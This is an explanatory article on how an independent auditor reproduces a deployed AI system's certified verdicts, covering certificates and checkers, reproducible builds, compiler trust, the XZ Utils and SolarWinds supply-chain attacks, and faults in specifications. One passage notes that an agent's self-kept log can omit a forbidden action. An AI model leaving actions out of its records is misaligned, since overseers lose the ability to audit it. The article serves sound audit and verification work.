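# Reproducing a deployed AI system's decisions from a certificate: an auditor's steps, assumptions and failure points

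## What a certified decision is and how an auditor reproduces it

A certified decision is an output of a computer system that comes with evidence an outsider can check. The system issues a *verdict*, which is a claim such as "this request was permitted" or "the output never exceeds this limit", and a *certificate*, which is a record that a simple program can use to confirm that the verdict follows. An independent auditor who has both can reproduce the verdict without trusting the company that issued it, and largely without trusting the company's software. The auditor always has to make some assumptions, and much of the work is identifying them.

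People who wrote graph algorithms and operating systems developed the idea in the 1990s. Recent proposals extend it to neural networks and to *AI agents*, programs that take actions on someone's behalf, such as placing orders or altering records.

### Two kinds of verdict

Some verdicts concern a single decision, such as when a hospital's agent asks to release a dose of a drug and the system permits it because a prescription exists and the dose is under a limit. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes how to attach evidence to such a verdict. Outside parties sign the relevant facts, and a central hub evaluates a written policy over them. Each log entry includes a cryptographic commitment to the entries before it, so nobody can change an old entry undetected. If a fact is computed, like the dose, the agent can run approved code and submit a proof that this code produced the number.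 The policy evaluation is deterministic (the same recorded facts always give the same answer), so a third party can reproduce the verdict by checking the signatures, confirming that they belong to this request, evaluating the policy again and checking the chain of log entries.

Other verdicts cover every input in a stated range, such as "the output never exceeds this limit". They require a proof, because a log of past behaviour cannot cover inputs that nobody has submitted yet. Anyone can overturn such a verdict by finding one input in the range for which it is false. Auditing a single decision takes trustworthy records and usually little mathematics, whereas an auditor of a range verdict has to check the proof and needs records mainly to establish which program the proof is about.

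A claim like "every action this agent took last month was permitted" differs from a range verdict because it combines many single-decision verdicts with a claim that none are missing. Completeness is the harder part to establish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that, unless someone arranges otherwise, the only full record of what an agent did is the one the agent itself keeps. For any history in which the agent behaved well, there is another possible history with one extra, forbidden action that the log omits. An auditor who reads only the log cannot tell the two apart, so an auditing rule that must never be wrong when it answers "supported" can never give that answer on such a log. The same argument applies to human approvals that only the audited party records.

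A verdict about one decision can also depend on a range of possible effects. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a design in which an agent attaches a proof to each call it wants to make, and a component named the Airlock checks the proof to reach a verdict on that call. Recomputing one outcome would not be enough, because the proof has to cover every effect the call could have in the designers' model, including cases that differ only in state hidden from the agent.

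### A running example

A very small system will serve to make the later steps concrete. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and it computes:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 + h2

The verdict is "y ≤ 1 for all inputs". The system is a very small neural network. The function max(0, s), called the *rectified linear unit* or ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks, and real networks contain thousands or millions of these units.

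An auditor can easily check a single decision by hand. If the log has x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.4, then h1 = 0.4, h2 = 0.2 and y = 0.6, which is within the limit. Checking the verdict about all inputs is harder. An auditor could try a grid of points in steps of 0.01, which makes 10,201 pairs, and would find no violation, but all other inputs would remain untested. There is also no margin for rounding error when x1 = 1, because the output is then (1 − x2) + x2, which is exactly 1. An implementation that rounded upward at those inputs would break the limit.

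The verdict is true, and a short certificate proves it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) works through a very similar example. It has two ReLU units on the same square of inputs, z1 = max(0, x1 − 3/4) and z2 = max(0, x2 − 3/4), and the claim is that z1 + z2 never exceeds 1/2. The paper's certificates consist of exact fractions, so a program can check them without rounding.

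### What the auditor receives, and what the auditor trusts

The *evidence package* is everything the issuer hands over. For the running example it would contain:

- the source code, about three lines, and the instructions for building the program from it
- the model weights, which here are the coefficients and offsets in the three formulas
- the *specification*, the precise statement of the property: for all x1 and x2 in [0,1], y ≤ 1
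- any machine-checked proofs, for instance that the code computes the formulas
- the solver query, which is the specification turned round: find x1 and x2 in [0,1] with y > 1
- the solver's answer, "no solution exists", and its certificate
- logs of inputs and outputs from the running system

A *solver* is a program that searches for an input satisfying a set of logical constraints, or reports that none exists. Solvers are large, heavily optimised programs that people keep changing. A *checker* is a small program that accepts or rejects a certificate without repeating the search. Larger arguments that cover a whole program are usually written in a *proof assistant*, software for writing mathematical proofs that a machine can verify. Its *proof kernel* is the part that decides whether a proof is valid. Designers keep both checkers and proof kernels small so that they are easier to inspect.

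A tool is *sound* if whatever it accepts is true. A sound checker may still reject good certificates, and one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains why auditors care more about the checker's soundness than the verifier's. Proving a neural network verifier correct is commonly intractable because its developers have tuned it for speed, whereas proving a simple checker correct is feasible. The checker therefore has to meet a higher standard than the verifier. The paper reports that the proof checker for Marabou, a well-known neural network verifier, is part of Marabou itself, so an auditor who wants independence would have to examine how much code the two share.

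The *trusted base* is every component and assumption that must be right for the audit's result to be right. In the running example, it includes the checker, the machine that runs it, the translation of the source code into a query, and the assumption that inputs stay between 0 and 1. The translation is easy to overlook. In *An Auditable Constraint Programming Solver*, Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström (2022) present a solver that logs a justification for every step of its reasoning, but they note that the step that rewrites the user's problem in the low-level form the checker works on cannot be audited directly.

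### Why "no counterexample exists" needs a certificate

Suppose the verdict had been "y ≤ 0.9", and someone offered the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 as a counterexample. The auditor runs it and gets y = 1, which proves the verdict false whether the input came from a careful search, a lucky guess or a malicious rival.

Now suppose the solver reports that no input violates "y ≤ 1". The auditor has no counterexample to run, and a solver with a bug that made it skip half the square would print the same answer. The solver therefore has to output the reasoning behind its answer so that the auditor can inspect it.

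*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains that for neural networks the reasons take the form of a tree. The solver splits the problem into cases, typically according to whether a given ReLU unit is at zero or above it, and keeps splitting until it can show that each remaining case is impossible. The certificate copies that tree and attaches to each leaf a list of numbers that proves the contradiction. Two units give at most four cases, but in general the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that storing the whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. A proof that no counterexample exists may therefore be far larger than a counterexample, which is a single input.

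Propositional logic, where every variable is simply true or false, offers a certificate small enough to read in full. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) uses four statements about x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of truth values satisfies all four statements, and the certificate proves this in two steps. Step 5 adds the statement "x" with the hint "1, 2", because if x were false, statement 1 would force y to be true and statement 2 would then fail. Step 6 derives a contradiction with the hint "5, 3, 4". Statement 5 makes x true, statement 3 then makes y true, and statement 4 fails. The checker looks up the numbered statements in the order given and confirms that each does what the hint requires. Because it never searches, it can be kept small enough to verify.

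### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, trace result-checking as far back as al-Khwarizmi's partial test for multiplication, but one bug strongly influenced the modern practice. In 1991 the software library LEDA added a program for deciding whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program used a well-known and correct algorithm, but in 1993 a researcher sent Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who worked on the library, a planar drawing of a graph that the program had declared non-planar. They took some days to find the programming error.

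When the program answered "planar", it already supplied an embedding, in effect a drawing. When it answered "non-planar", it supplied no evidence, and users had accepted the answer partly because they knew the algorithm was sound. Mehlhorn and Näher decided that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check. A theorem of the early twentieth century provided the justification for non-planar graphs. It shows that every such graph contains a stretched copy of one of two small graphs that can't be drawn without a crossing, so the program can output that copy as evidence. A user only needs to understand why a graph containing such a copy can't be planar, not why every non-planar graph contains one. The program was slower at first, since the earliest certifying version ran in quadratic time and the old program had run in linear time.

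A *certifying algorithm* takes an input x and returns an output y together with a witness w, which is the certificate. A checker reads all three and accepts only if w proves that y is right for x. This matters for audits because many algorithms assume something about their input, and the certificate may prove only that either the assumption fails or the answer is right. McConnell and colleagues give binary search as an example. To justify "17 is not in this list", the program returns two neighbouring entries, one below 17 and one above. If the list isn't sorted, the certificate still passes, but the answer may be wrong.

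Proof-carrying code extended the certificate from a single output to a whole program, covering all its inputs. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an operating system kernel that has to run untrusted code, such as network packet filters. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy with three parts: a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula stating that the program is safe, a set of axioms for proving such formulas, and a precondition describing the state in which the kernel will call the code. The code's author proves the formula and ships the proof with the machine code. The kernel then recomputes the formula from the code it received and checks that the enclosed proof proves it.

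Recomputing the formula protects against tampering. If someone alters the code, the formula will very likely change and the old proof will no longer fit. If the altered code still passes, it is still safe. In Necula and Lee's experiments with four packet filters, their theorem prover (which they call a toy) took about 5 to 10 seconds to find each proof when it needed no human help, and the kernel's part of the work took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Their checker was about five pages of C. They also compared the method with digital signatures, which establish where code came from but not whether it is safe.

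The guarantee holds only if the kernel calls the code in a state that meets the precondition. It also assumes a simplified description of the processor, from which Necula and Lee deliberately left out caches, timing and interrupts.

Logic solvers adopted certificates on a larger scale. *Certifying Algorithms for Automated Reasoning* (Bjørner, Heule and colleagues, 2025) describes the now usual routine: run the solver to get an answer and a proof, give both to a checker along with the problem, and accept the answer if the checker finds the proof valid. The guarantee covers only that answer, not the solver in general, so a buggy solver can still produce a trustworthy result. The check can also expose errors caused by a compiler or faulty hardware. Anyone who stores the problem, answer and proof can verify the answer years later without access to the solver, and an outside audit depends on this.

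*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that systems accept selected actions from AI agents only with a certificate that the action satisfies its policy. It presents the scheme as a cryptographic analogue of proof-carrying code. In some versions, the verifier can check the certificate without seeing the private data behind it, which could help an auditor whose client will not disclose everything.

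### The steps of an audit

An audit of a range verdict has five steps. They are ordered so that the auditor learns early whether the proof is about a program in use, since even a flawless proof is useless if nobody runs the program.

| Step | What the auditor does | What success establishes | What it does not establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the deployed program | Builds the program from source and compares it, and the model weights, with what is running | The audited source and weights are the ones in use | That the program is correct, or that the compiler translated it faithfully |
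| Examine the specification | Compares the formal statement and its assumptions with the verdict in plain words | A proof of this statement would answer the question people are asking | That the statement is true, or that its assumptions hold in use |
| Rebuild the proof | Runs the proof kernel on the proofs from a clean start and lists every axiom | The theorem follows from those axioms | That the axioms are true, including any that stand in for solver answers |
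| Check the solver answers | Runs a checker on each certificate | Each query has no solution | That the query matches the source and the specification |
| Tie them to the running system | Compares the proof's arithmetic with the machine's and replays logged decisions | The system behaved as the proof's model predicts on those inputs | That it does so on other inputs, or that the log is complete |

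Checking a single decision takes fewer steps. The auditor still identifies the program and reads the rule, but then authenticates the recorded facts and re-evaluates the rule. *Replay* means running the deployed system itself on logged inputs to see whether it gives the logged output.

"We reproduced the result" can refer to three different amounts of work. *Re-checking* means running a checker on the supplied certificate. *Re-running* means running the solver again on the supplied query, which catches a doctored answer file or a temporary hardware fault but usually repeats the solver's own mistakes. *Re-deriving* means building the query again from the source and the specification, then proving it.

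The difference matters when the query is wrong. Suppose an engineer at the issuing company mistypes the running example's query, so the solver looks for inputs with y > 2 instead of y > 1. The solver correctly finds none, and its certificate is valid. An auditor can successfully re-check the certificate or re-run the solver without learning whether y can exceed 1. The verdict happens to be true, but only an auditor who re-derives the query will notice the mistake.

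Re-deriving a formula doesn't always require repeating the long search for its proof. Necula and Lee's kernel quickly re-derives the formula, then checks a proof that someone else found. An auditor can do the same with solver queries if the regenerated query matches the supplied one closely enough for the old certificate to apply. Otherwise, the auditor has to run a solver on the new query.

### Reproduced, not reproduced, refuted

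An audit ends in one of three verdicts. The verdict is *reproduced* if every step succeeded, and the auditor's report then lists the assumptions that result depends on. It is *refuted* if the auditor has a concrete counterexample, which is either an input inside the stated range for which the deployed program breaks the specification or, for a single decision, authentic facts under which the rule gives the opposite answer. In all other cases, the verdict is *not reproduced*.

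An input outside the stated range does not refute the verdict. In the running example, x1 = 1.2 and x2 = 0 give y = 1.4, well over the limit, but the verdict covers only inputs between 0 and 1. If such inputs reach the system in practice, the auditor has found a false assumption about the range, which may be more serious than a refutation.

A failed reproduction does not show that the verdict is false, because the auditor may only have run out of time. The solver that Gocht and colleagues built took 8.2 seconds to solve one benchmark puzzle, and about seven minutes when it also wrote a log. Verifying the whole log would take an estimated 39 days, based on progress through the first tenth. An auditor with only a week would have to report the answer as "not reproduced", even though nothing suggests it is wrong and the researchers verified complete proofs for smaller instances of the same puzzle.

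In other cases the certificate is at fault. One of the same researchers had assumed that the simplest kind of justification would cover every inference their solver draws from a particular constraint. It usually did, but gaps in that coverage can make a checker reject a log even when the inference is valid. McConnell and colleagues note that when a check fails, either the output is wrong or only the certificate is, and that a user should distrust the output in both cases. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, but it would be a mistake for an auditor to report the rejection as a finding that the system broke its limit.

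A result of "not reproduced" can still justify keeping a system out of service, because whoever issues a certified verdict has agreed to supply working evidence. How suspicious the result is depends on where the audit stopped, so the auditor should report this. A rejected certificate that the issuer cannot replace is much more worrying than a compiler version that is no longer available.

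## Source code and build: is the audited program the one that runs?

A proof about a program is usually about its source code, but the computer runs a different file. A *compiler* translates the source into machine instructions, and build scripts add libraries and package everything together. Few auditors can read the resulting file directly, so the practical way to connect it to the source is to rebuild it and check whether the two files match. A build is *reproducible* if independent people who start from the same source, tools and instructions get bit-for-bit identical files.

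### Rebuilding the program

The auditor first fixes every input to the build: the exact versions of the source, the outside libraries it uses (its *dependencies*) and the compiler, plus the compiler's settings. Even finding the right source can be difficult. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, ran two automatic rebuilding tools on 10,449 releases from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software. One of the tools, macaron, failed on 3,343 releases, and in 42% of those failures it couldn't identify the source. A build can also succeed from the wrong source. For version 1.5.2 of the package freezegun, macaron used a build record that pointed slightly too early in the project's history. The build completed but produced version 1.5.1.

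Version labels do not reliably identify source code, because a project can move a label to different code after publication. The auditor should identify the source by its *hash*, a short number computed from the contents. In practice, nobody can construct different contents with the same hash.

The auditor then builds the program in a clean environment, typically a virtual machine that holds only the listed tools. If the audit takes place years after the release, some of those tools may no longer be available. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid app store had once confirmed as reproducible. They had to infer the operating system for each build from the app's publication date, since F-Droid kept no explicit record of it. About 84% still built. Missing dependencies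 caused about 76% of the failures, and in another 10% the source was gone.

Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, did much better with Nix, a package manager that runs each build in a sandbox where it can reach only its declared inputs. More than 99% of 709,816 packages rebuilt successfully. However, they took the source and build environments from the Nix project's own archive, so the rebuilds did not depend on third parties still offering them. An issuer should likewise include the dependencies themselves in the auditor's evidence package, not just a list of their names and versions.

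An auditor can confirm that the rebuilt file matches the issuer's file by checking that their hashes are equal. If they aren't, a tool called diffoscope can unpack both files layer by layer and show where they differ.

For the last comparison, the auditor has to read the program in service off the machine by a route that the audited software doesn't control, as assessors did at the Sizewell B nuclear power station when they compared source code with the contents of memory chips. A copy from the issuer's download page doesn't establish what is running, and neither does a hash reported by the machine, because altered software can report the hash of the unaltered version. The finding holds only for the time of the inspection, since the operator can install a different program afterwards. Malka and colleagues recommend that independent builders publish signed hashes and that package managers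 check these before installing anything, but they found that most of the infrastructure for this did not exist yet.

A match shows that this source and these tools produce the deployed program, but not that the program is correct. If a programmer had written the second line of the running example as h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 0.5), the rebuild would still match, and the output could reach 1.5. A match also doesn't rule out malicious code in the source. In 2021 attackers broke into the server that held the source of the programming language PHP and added a back door, which *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) gives as an example of an attack through the source. The developers noticed before any official release, but if they hadn't, an auditor who rebuilt the release from that source would have found no discrepancy.

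### Why honest builds differ

Many build tools write the current time into the files they produce. Others record the folder where the build ran, or pack files in the order the operating system lists them, which isn't fixed. When a build runs several processes in parallel, the order in which they finish can also affect the output. Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues list most of these causes in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* and name timestamps as the main one.

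Malka and colleagues searched the differences in 86,317 Nix packages that had been rebuilt, but not identically, and found a build date in 14.8%. Environment variables, which on Nix include the number of processor cores, and random build identifiers each accounted for 2.2%. Details of the machine's operating system accounted for 1.3%. Together, these four causes explained the differences in a fifth of the packages, so the automatic search left most of the differences unexplained.

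A change to a single tool can make thousands of builds unreproducible. In June 2020 only 6% of the Python packages in Nix were reproducible, because an update to the installer pip had changed how it compiled files. By April 2023 the figure was 98%. Fixing a build tool can also repair many builds at once. For example, the tool can read a fixed date from an agreed setting instead of the clock, and sort file lists before packing them.

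### How often rebuilds match

Benedetti and colleagues tested 4,000 packages from each of six software collections by building each package more than once under varied conditions, such as different times, language settings and file orders. Almost all Rust and JavaScript packages came out identical, but very few or none did for PyPI, Ruby and the Java collection Maven. With reconfigured or slightly patched packaging tools, almost all packages in those three matched too.

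Benedetti and colleagues compared their own builds with each other, but an auditor has to match a file that someone else built, often long ago and on an undocumented machine. Several studies have attempted this kind of matching on a large scale, including *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) and *AROMA+* (Keshani, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026).

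| Study | What the researchers tried to rebuild | Share they could rebuild | Share of those identical to the published file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malka and colleagues, Nix | 1.32 million builds from 29 dates between 2015 and 2024 | Nearly all, apart from one bad period in 2015 | 35% in 2015, up to 93% in 2024 |
| Nanni and colleagues, F-Droid | 18,904 app versions that had matched once before | 84% | 94% |
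| Dietrich and White, PyPI | 10,449 releases without compiled parts | 68% with one tool, 57% with the other | 15% and 19% |
| Keshani and colleagues, Maven | One random release from each of about 480,000 projects | 32% | 12% |

The rates are highest where one organisation controls the build tools for the whole collection. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has also worked on this for a decade. In May 2026 its release team began blocking new packages that nobody can reproduce, although it will allow exceptions (Gevers, 2026, *Re: bits from the release team*). The news site It's FOSS reported that, among packages for Debian's next release that work on any type of processor, 23,731 matched when rebuilt at that point and 414 did not. PyPI, by contrast, has no defined way to perform a reproducible build (Cannon, 2026, *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*).

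The PyPI figures also leave out 1,731 releases with compiled parts, because neither tool can rebuild them. Much of the software that runs neural networks has compiled parts, so the results for an AI system could be worse than those in the table.

Dietrich and White respond to the low rates with a weaker test. Their program daleq4py strips out details that shouldn't affect behaviour, such as comments, line endings and the name of the packaging tool, and compares what is left. When the source files matched, it accepted 60% of one tool's rebuilds and 79% of the other's. The auditor must then also trust the stripping rules, which Dietrich and White checked by careful reading rather than machine proof. Malka and colleagues doubt that the test needs relaxing, given how well Nix does. Their position seems better for a certified system, at least for the issuer's own code. The issuer controls its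 build and has chosen to offer checkable evidence, so an auditor can reasonably insist on identical bits there and keep the weaker test for outside libraries.

### A release that differed from its visible source

In 2020 attackers altered SolarWinds's build system, and the company then shipped malicious programs signed with its own keys. The visible source was clean, so rebuilding from it would have exposed the attack. The 2024 attack on XZ Utils, a compression library widely used on Linux, was harder to catch.

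*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reconstructs how the XZ Utils back door worked. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan added two files to the public source repository that looked like test data for the compressor but contained the back door in disguised form. The build script that extracted it, build-to-host.m4, was not in the repository. Jia Tan put it only in the release archives uploaded by hand for version 5.6.0, and Linux distributions build from such archives. Anyone reading the repository would have seen some odd test files that nothing used, while the packaged library could inject code into the server program that handles remote logins.

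Debian's rebuilding project did not detect the attack because, as Benedetti and colleagues explain, it built from the release archive and so reproduced the compromised program. An auditor should instead build from the repository and compare the release archive with it file by file. Honest projects will also show differences, because release tools routinely generate extra files, as *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) notes. The auditor can run the same release tools to check that they generate the same extra files, and should seek an explanation for any extra file they don't generate.

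### Thompson's compiler attack and Wheeler's reply

Rebuilding a program with the issuer's compiler can't reveal a fault in that compiler, because the auditor's copy has the same fault. In 1984 Ken Thompson described how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker makes two changes to the compiler's source. The first makes the compiler add a back door when it compiles the login program. The second makes it insert both changes when it compiles a compiler. The attacker builds this altered compiler once, installs it as the official one and then restores the original source. Reading the compiler's source now reveals nothing wrong, and recompiling it produces the altered version again, so an auditor's rebuild still matches the issuer's program.

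Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, sets out a test that uses a second compiler of independent origin. In the simplest case the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source with itself. The auditor then does the following:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result has different machine instructions from the suspect, because the second compiler translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source describes.
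2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new file, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler is clean, it and the compiler from step 1 are two translations of the same source, so they produce the same output from any given source and the files in step 3 match. If the suspect contains Thompson's trap, it has instructions that the new file lacks, and the comparison fails.

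The test needs a compiler whose output doesn't vary from run to run. It also assumes that the second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source correctly and doesn't contain the same trap. The second compiler can be slow and can have bugs that this source never triggers. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source. Somebody still has to read that source, which may contain ordinary mistakes that make the compiler mistranslate other programs.

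### Compilers that make mistakes

Many projects that prove properties of source code accept the risk of compiler error. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that verifies automatically generated C code. CopilotVerifier uses the version of the Clang compiler that the user has installed, and the user has to make sure that a different version or different settings don't change what the program does. An auditor who accepts such a proof has to add Clang to the trusted base.

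One way to avoid this is to use a compiler with a correctness proof. The best-known example is CompCert, which compiles a large part of the C language. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, state its theorem roughly as follows. If CompCert succeeds in compiling a program, and the program never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source. The theorem doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the audited program has none.

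The proof doesn't cover all of CompCert. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists parts that users have to trust, including the front end that simplifies ordinary C, the formal description of what C programs mean, and a step that expands certain shorthand instructions into real ones. The paper also describes recently detected bugs. CompCert wrote out one rarely used instruction in the wrong order, and its formal description of two shorthand instructions omitted the fact that they overwrite certain registers. The proof can't catch errors like these because they are in code it doesn't cover or in the assumptions it starts from.

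Random testing, in which researchers automatically generate large numbers of C programs and check whether the compiled versions misbehave, has produced similar evidence. The Csmith project, which published the best-known study of this kind in 2011, found wrong-code errors in CompCert's unproved front end and none in its proved parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) cites such testing as independent confirmation that CompCert's bug rate is orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. The nuclear platform's developers strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that the proof doesn't cover, and an auditor can check that an issuer has done the same.

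The other way is *translation validation*, which leaves the compiler as it is and checks each compilation. A validator reads the source and the compiled code and accepts only if it can establish that they behave the same. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) points out that a validator may be unsound. Proving the validator sound gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler, and may be much easier because a validator can be smaller and simpler. In the extreme case, the compiler supplies a complete proof with each compiled program, and the validator only has to check that proof, much like the kernel in Necula and Lee's experiments.

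The largest well-known case is seL4, an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof about its C source. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) summarises how researchers validated its binary, which gcc, an ordinary compiler, had produced from 9,500 lines of C. One tool translated the binary into logic and produced a proof that the translation was faithful. The researchers then put both the binary and the source into a common graph language and used solvers to prove, function by function, that the binary does what the source allows. For each loop, they had to find a point where the two versions correspond, using rules of thumb. If these proofs succeed, properties proved about the source also hold for the machine code that the processor executes.

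The researchers also had to edit the kernel's source by hand, changing some data types to remove padding and rewriting two functions. An auditor should therefore check that the proof about the source and the validation of the binary cover the same version. The auditor must also assume that the solvers' answers are correct, unless they come with certificates.

An auditor often can't choose between the two methods, because the issuer has already chosen a compiler. If the issuer used gcc, CompCert's theorem doesn't apply, and switching compilers would mean deploying a different program. Translation validation works with the existing binary, but someone has to repeat it for every new build. It may fail only because the validator couldn't verify a correct optimisation, in which case the verdict is "not reproduced" rather than "refuted".

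### What an AI system adds

Two deployments with identical source code can give different answers to the same input, because most of the items below are in other files.

| Item | What it does | Does a hash of the source code cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Hold the numbers learned in training | No, they are in separate files |
| Tokenizer | Cuts text into the numbered pieces that a language model reads | The code, but usually not the vocabulary file |
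| Preprocessing | Scales, crops or reorders inputs | The code, but not settings it reads from elsewhere |
| Configuration | Sets thresholds, limits and standing instructions | Only if the issuer stores it with the source |
| Quantization | Stores the weights with less precision to save memory and time | No, it creates a new weight file |
| Export | Rewrites the model in another tool's format | No, it creates a new model file |

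The auditor needs a hash for each of these files and has to check the file in service against it, as with the program. Rail assessors already validate an installation's configuration data separately from its software.

Auditors usually can't rebuild weights as they can compiled code, because repeating the training of a large model is expensive and may not give the same numbers. This matters less for a range verdict, since the proof is about the numbers in the file, however they were produced. The auditor needs to know that the deployed system uses those same numbers.

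Even a small mismatch can make the verdict false. Suppose an engineer quantizes the running example by rounding every coefficient and offset in the formulas for h1 and h2 to the nearest multiple of 0.15, so each 1 becomes 1.05. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0 the output is now 1.05, and the verdict is false for the deployed system even though the proof about the original weights is correct.

A preprocessing fault can be harder to notice. If a configuration file swaps the two inputs, the output still never exceeds 1, so the range verdict still holds. But for x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.4, the system returns 0.2 instead of 0.6. An auditor checking a single decision would get the wrong answer even with the correct source code and weights.

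Export tools make mistakes of this sort. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) examined 200 failures in two programs that convert models to ONNX, a common format for moving neural networks between tools. The converter crashed in 56% of the cases. In 33% it produced a wrong model, largely because it had faulty algorithms or mishandled data types. About three quarters of all failures arose when the converter translated the network's individual operations. Because the study examined only failures, its figures don't measure how often conversions go wrong. A crash does little harm to an audit because it produces no model. A wrong model may run normally but give different outputs, even though every hash of the source and the original weights still matches.

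The auditor can repeat the conversion with the same version of the tool and compare hashes. A match shows where the deployed model came from, but repeating the conversion also repeats any bug in the tool. It is better to prove the verdict directly about the converted file, because then nobody has to trust the converter. If the issuer has a proof only for the original weights, the auditor needs a proved bound on how far the outputs of the two models can differ, and the original model's output must stay below the limit by at least that much. The running example has no such margin, since its output already reaches 1.

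## Specification and assumptions: does the proof answer the right question?

Once the auditor knows which program is running, they read the formal specification, because a proof can establish only that the program satisfies it. People rely on the verdict as stated in plain words, and nobody can prove that a formal specification matches an intention that exists only in ordinary language. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the first limit on its guarantee for a collection of machine-verified bug fixes.

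### Four faults in the running example

The running example's specification is "for all x1 and x2 in [0,1], y ≤ 1". Each change below alters one line, and a correct proof still exists after each change.

| Fault | The changed line | Why the proof no longer supports the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specification is weaker than the requirement | "y ≤ 1" becomes "h1 ≤ 1" | Nothing limits h2, so the second unit could output 50 |
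| The specification holds vacuously | "0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1" becomes "1 ≤ x1 ≤ 0" | No input meets the condition, so a solver will prove any claim about y, even y ≤ −5 |
| The specification omits an assumption about the environment | In the program, the line for h2 reads x2 from its sensor a second time | The proof treats x2 as one fixed number, but the reading can change between the two lines |
| Someone mistranslated the written rule | The written rule limits y whenever *either* input is above 0.5, and the formal version has *both* | The proof doesn't cover x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |

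The environment fault can break the limit even though every sensor reading is in range. Suppose x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 when the first line runs, so h1 = 1. If x2 rises to 1 before the second line reads it, then h2 = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and y = 2.

The other three changes don't alter the program, so its output still never exceeds 1. An auditor who only tests the program will find nothing wrong. But if the issuer later releases a version that exceeds the limit, the proof may well still pass.

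### Bugs in systems with machine-checked proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several servers consistent, which requires protocols that are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, despite searching there for more than eight months.

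Eleven bugs were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Nine of these made servers crash or hang. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages, and a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. Verdi's server treated each network read as a whole request, and crashed when a read returned only part of one. In another Verdi bug, code generated from the proved source ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof hadn't accounted for the limit on stack memory.

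Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's servers ignore repeated requests, so a client that sends "add one" twice because of a network fault adds only one. The specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. The developers replied that they knew about the gap and that their target consistency standard, as they understood it, didn't include this guarantee. They added a comment to the source to make that clear. Their reading may be right, but the word "verified" would still have misled a customer who expected the usual behaviour.

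The other specification bug was in a client program for Chapar that uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. Instead, it checked for the post again, inside a branch that ran only when the post was present, so the check could never fail.

The last three bugs were in the verification tools. One of them made IronFleet's build tool report success for any program at all if the underlying prover crashed. (A tool that works properly can also mislead if someone gives it the wrong input file, as with the mistyped query "y > 2".)

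Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to give reliable proportions. The absence of protocol bugs is more informative, because a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems included 12. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A mistake in proved code survives only if another mistake, in the specification or the verifier, happens to hide it, whereas in unproved code one mistake is enough. The faulty interface components typically came to only a few hundred lines, which is short enough for an auditor to read closely.

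### Assumptions about the outside world

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) gives an example of a proof that depends on how another car behaves. A neural network controls the brakes of a car that is following another. Let v be the speed at which the gap is closing and B a fixed braking rate. The proof shows that the cars never collide if the gap exceeds v²/(2B), the network brakes at B or harder, and the car in front keeps a constant speed.

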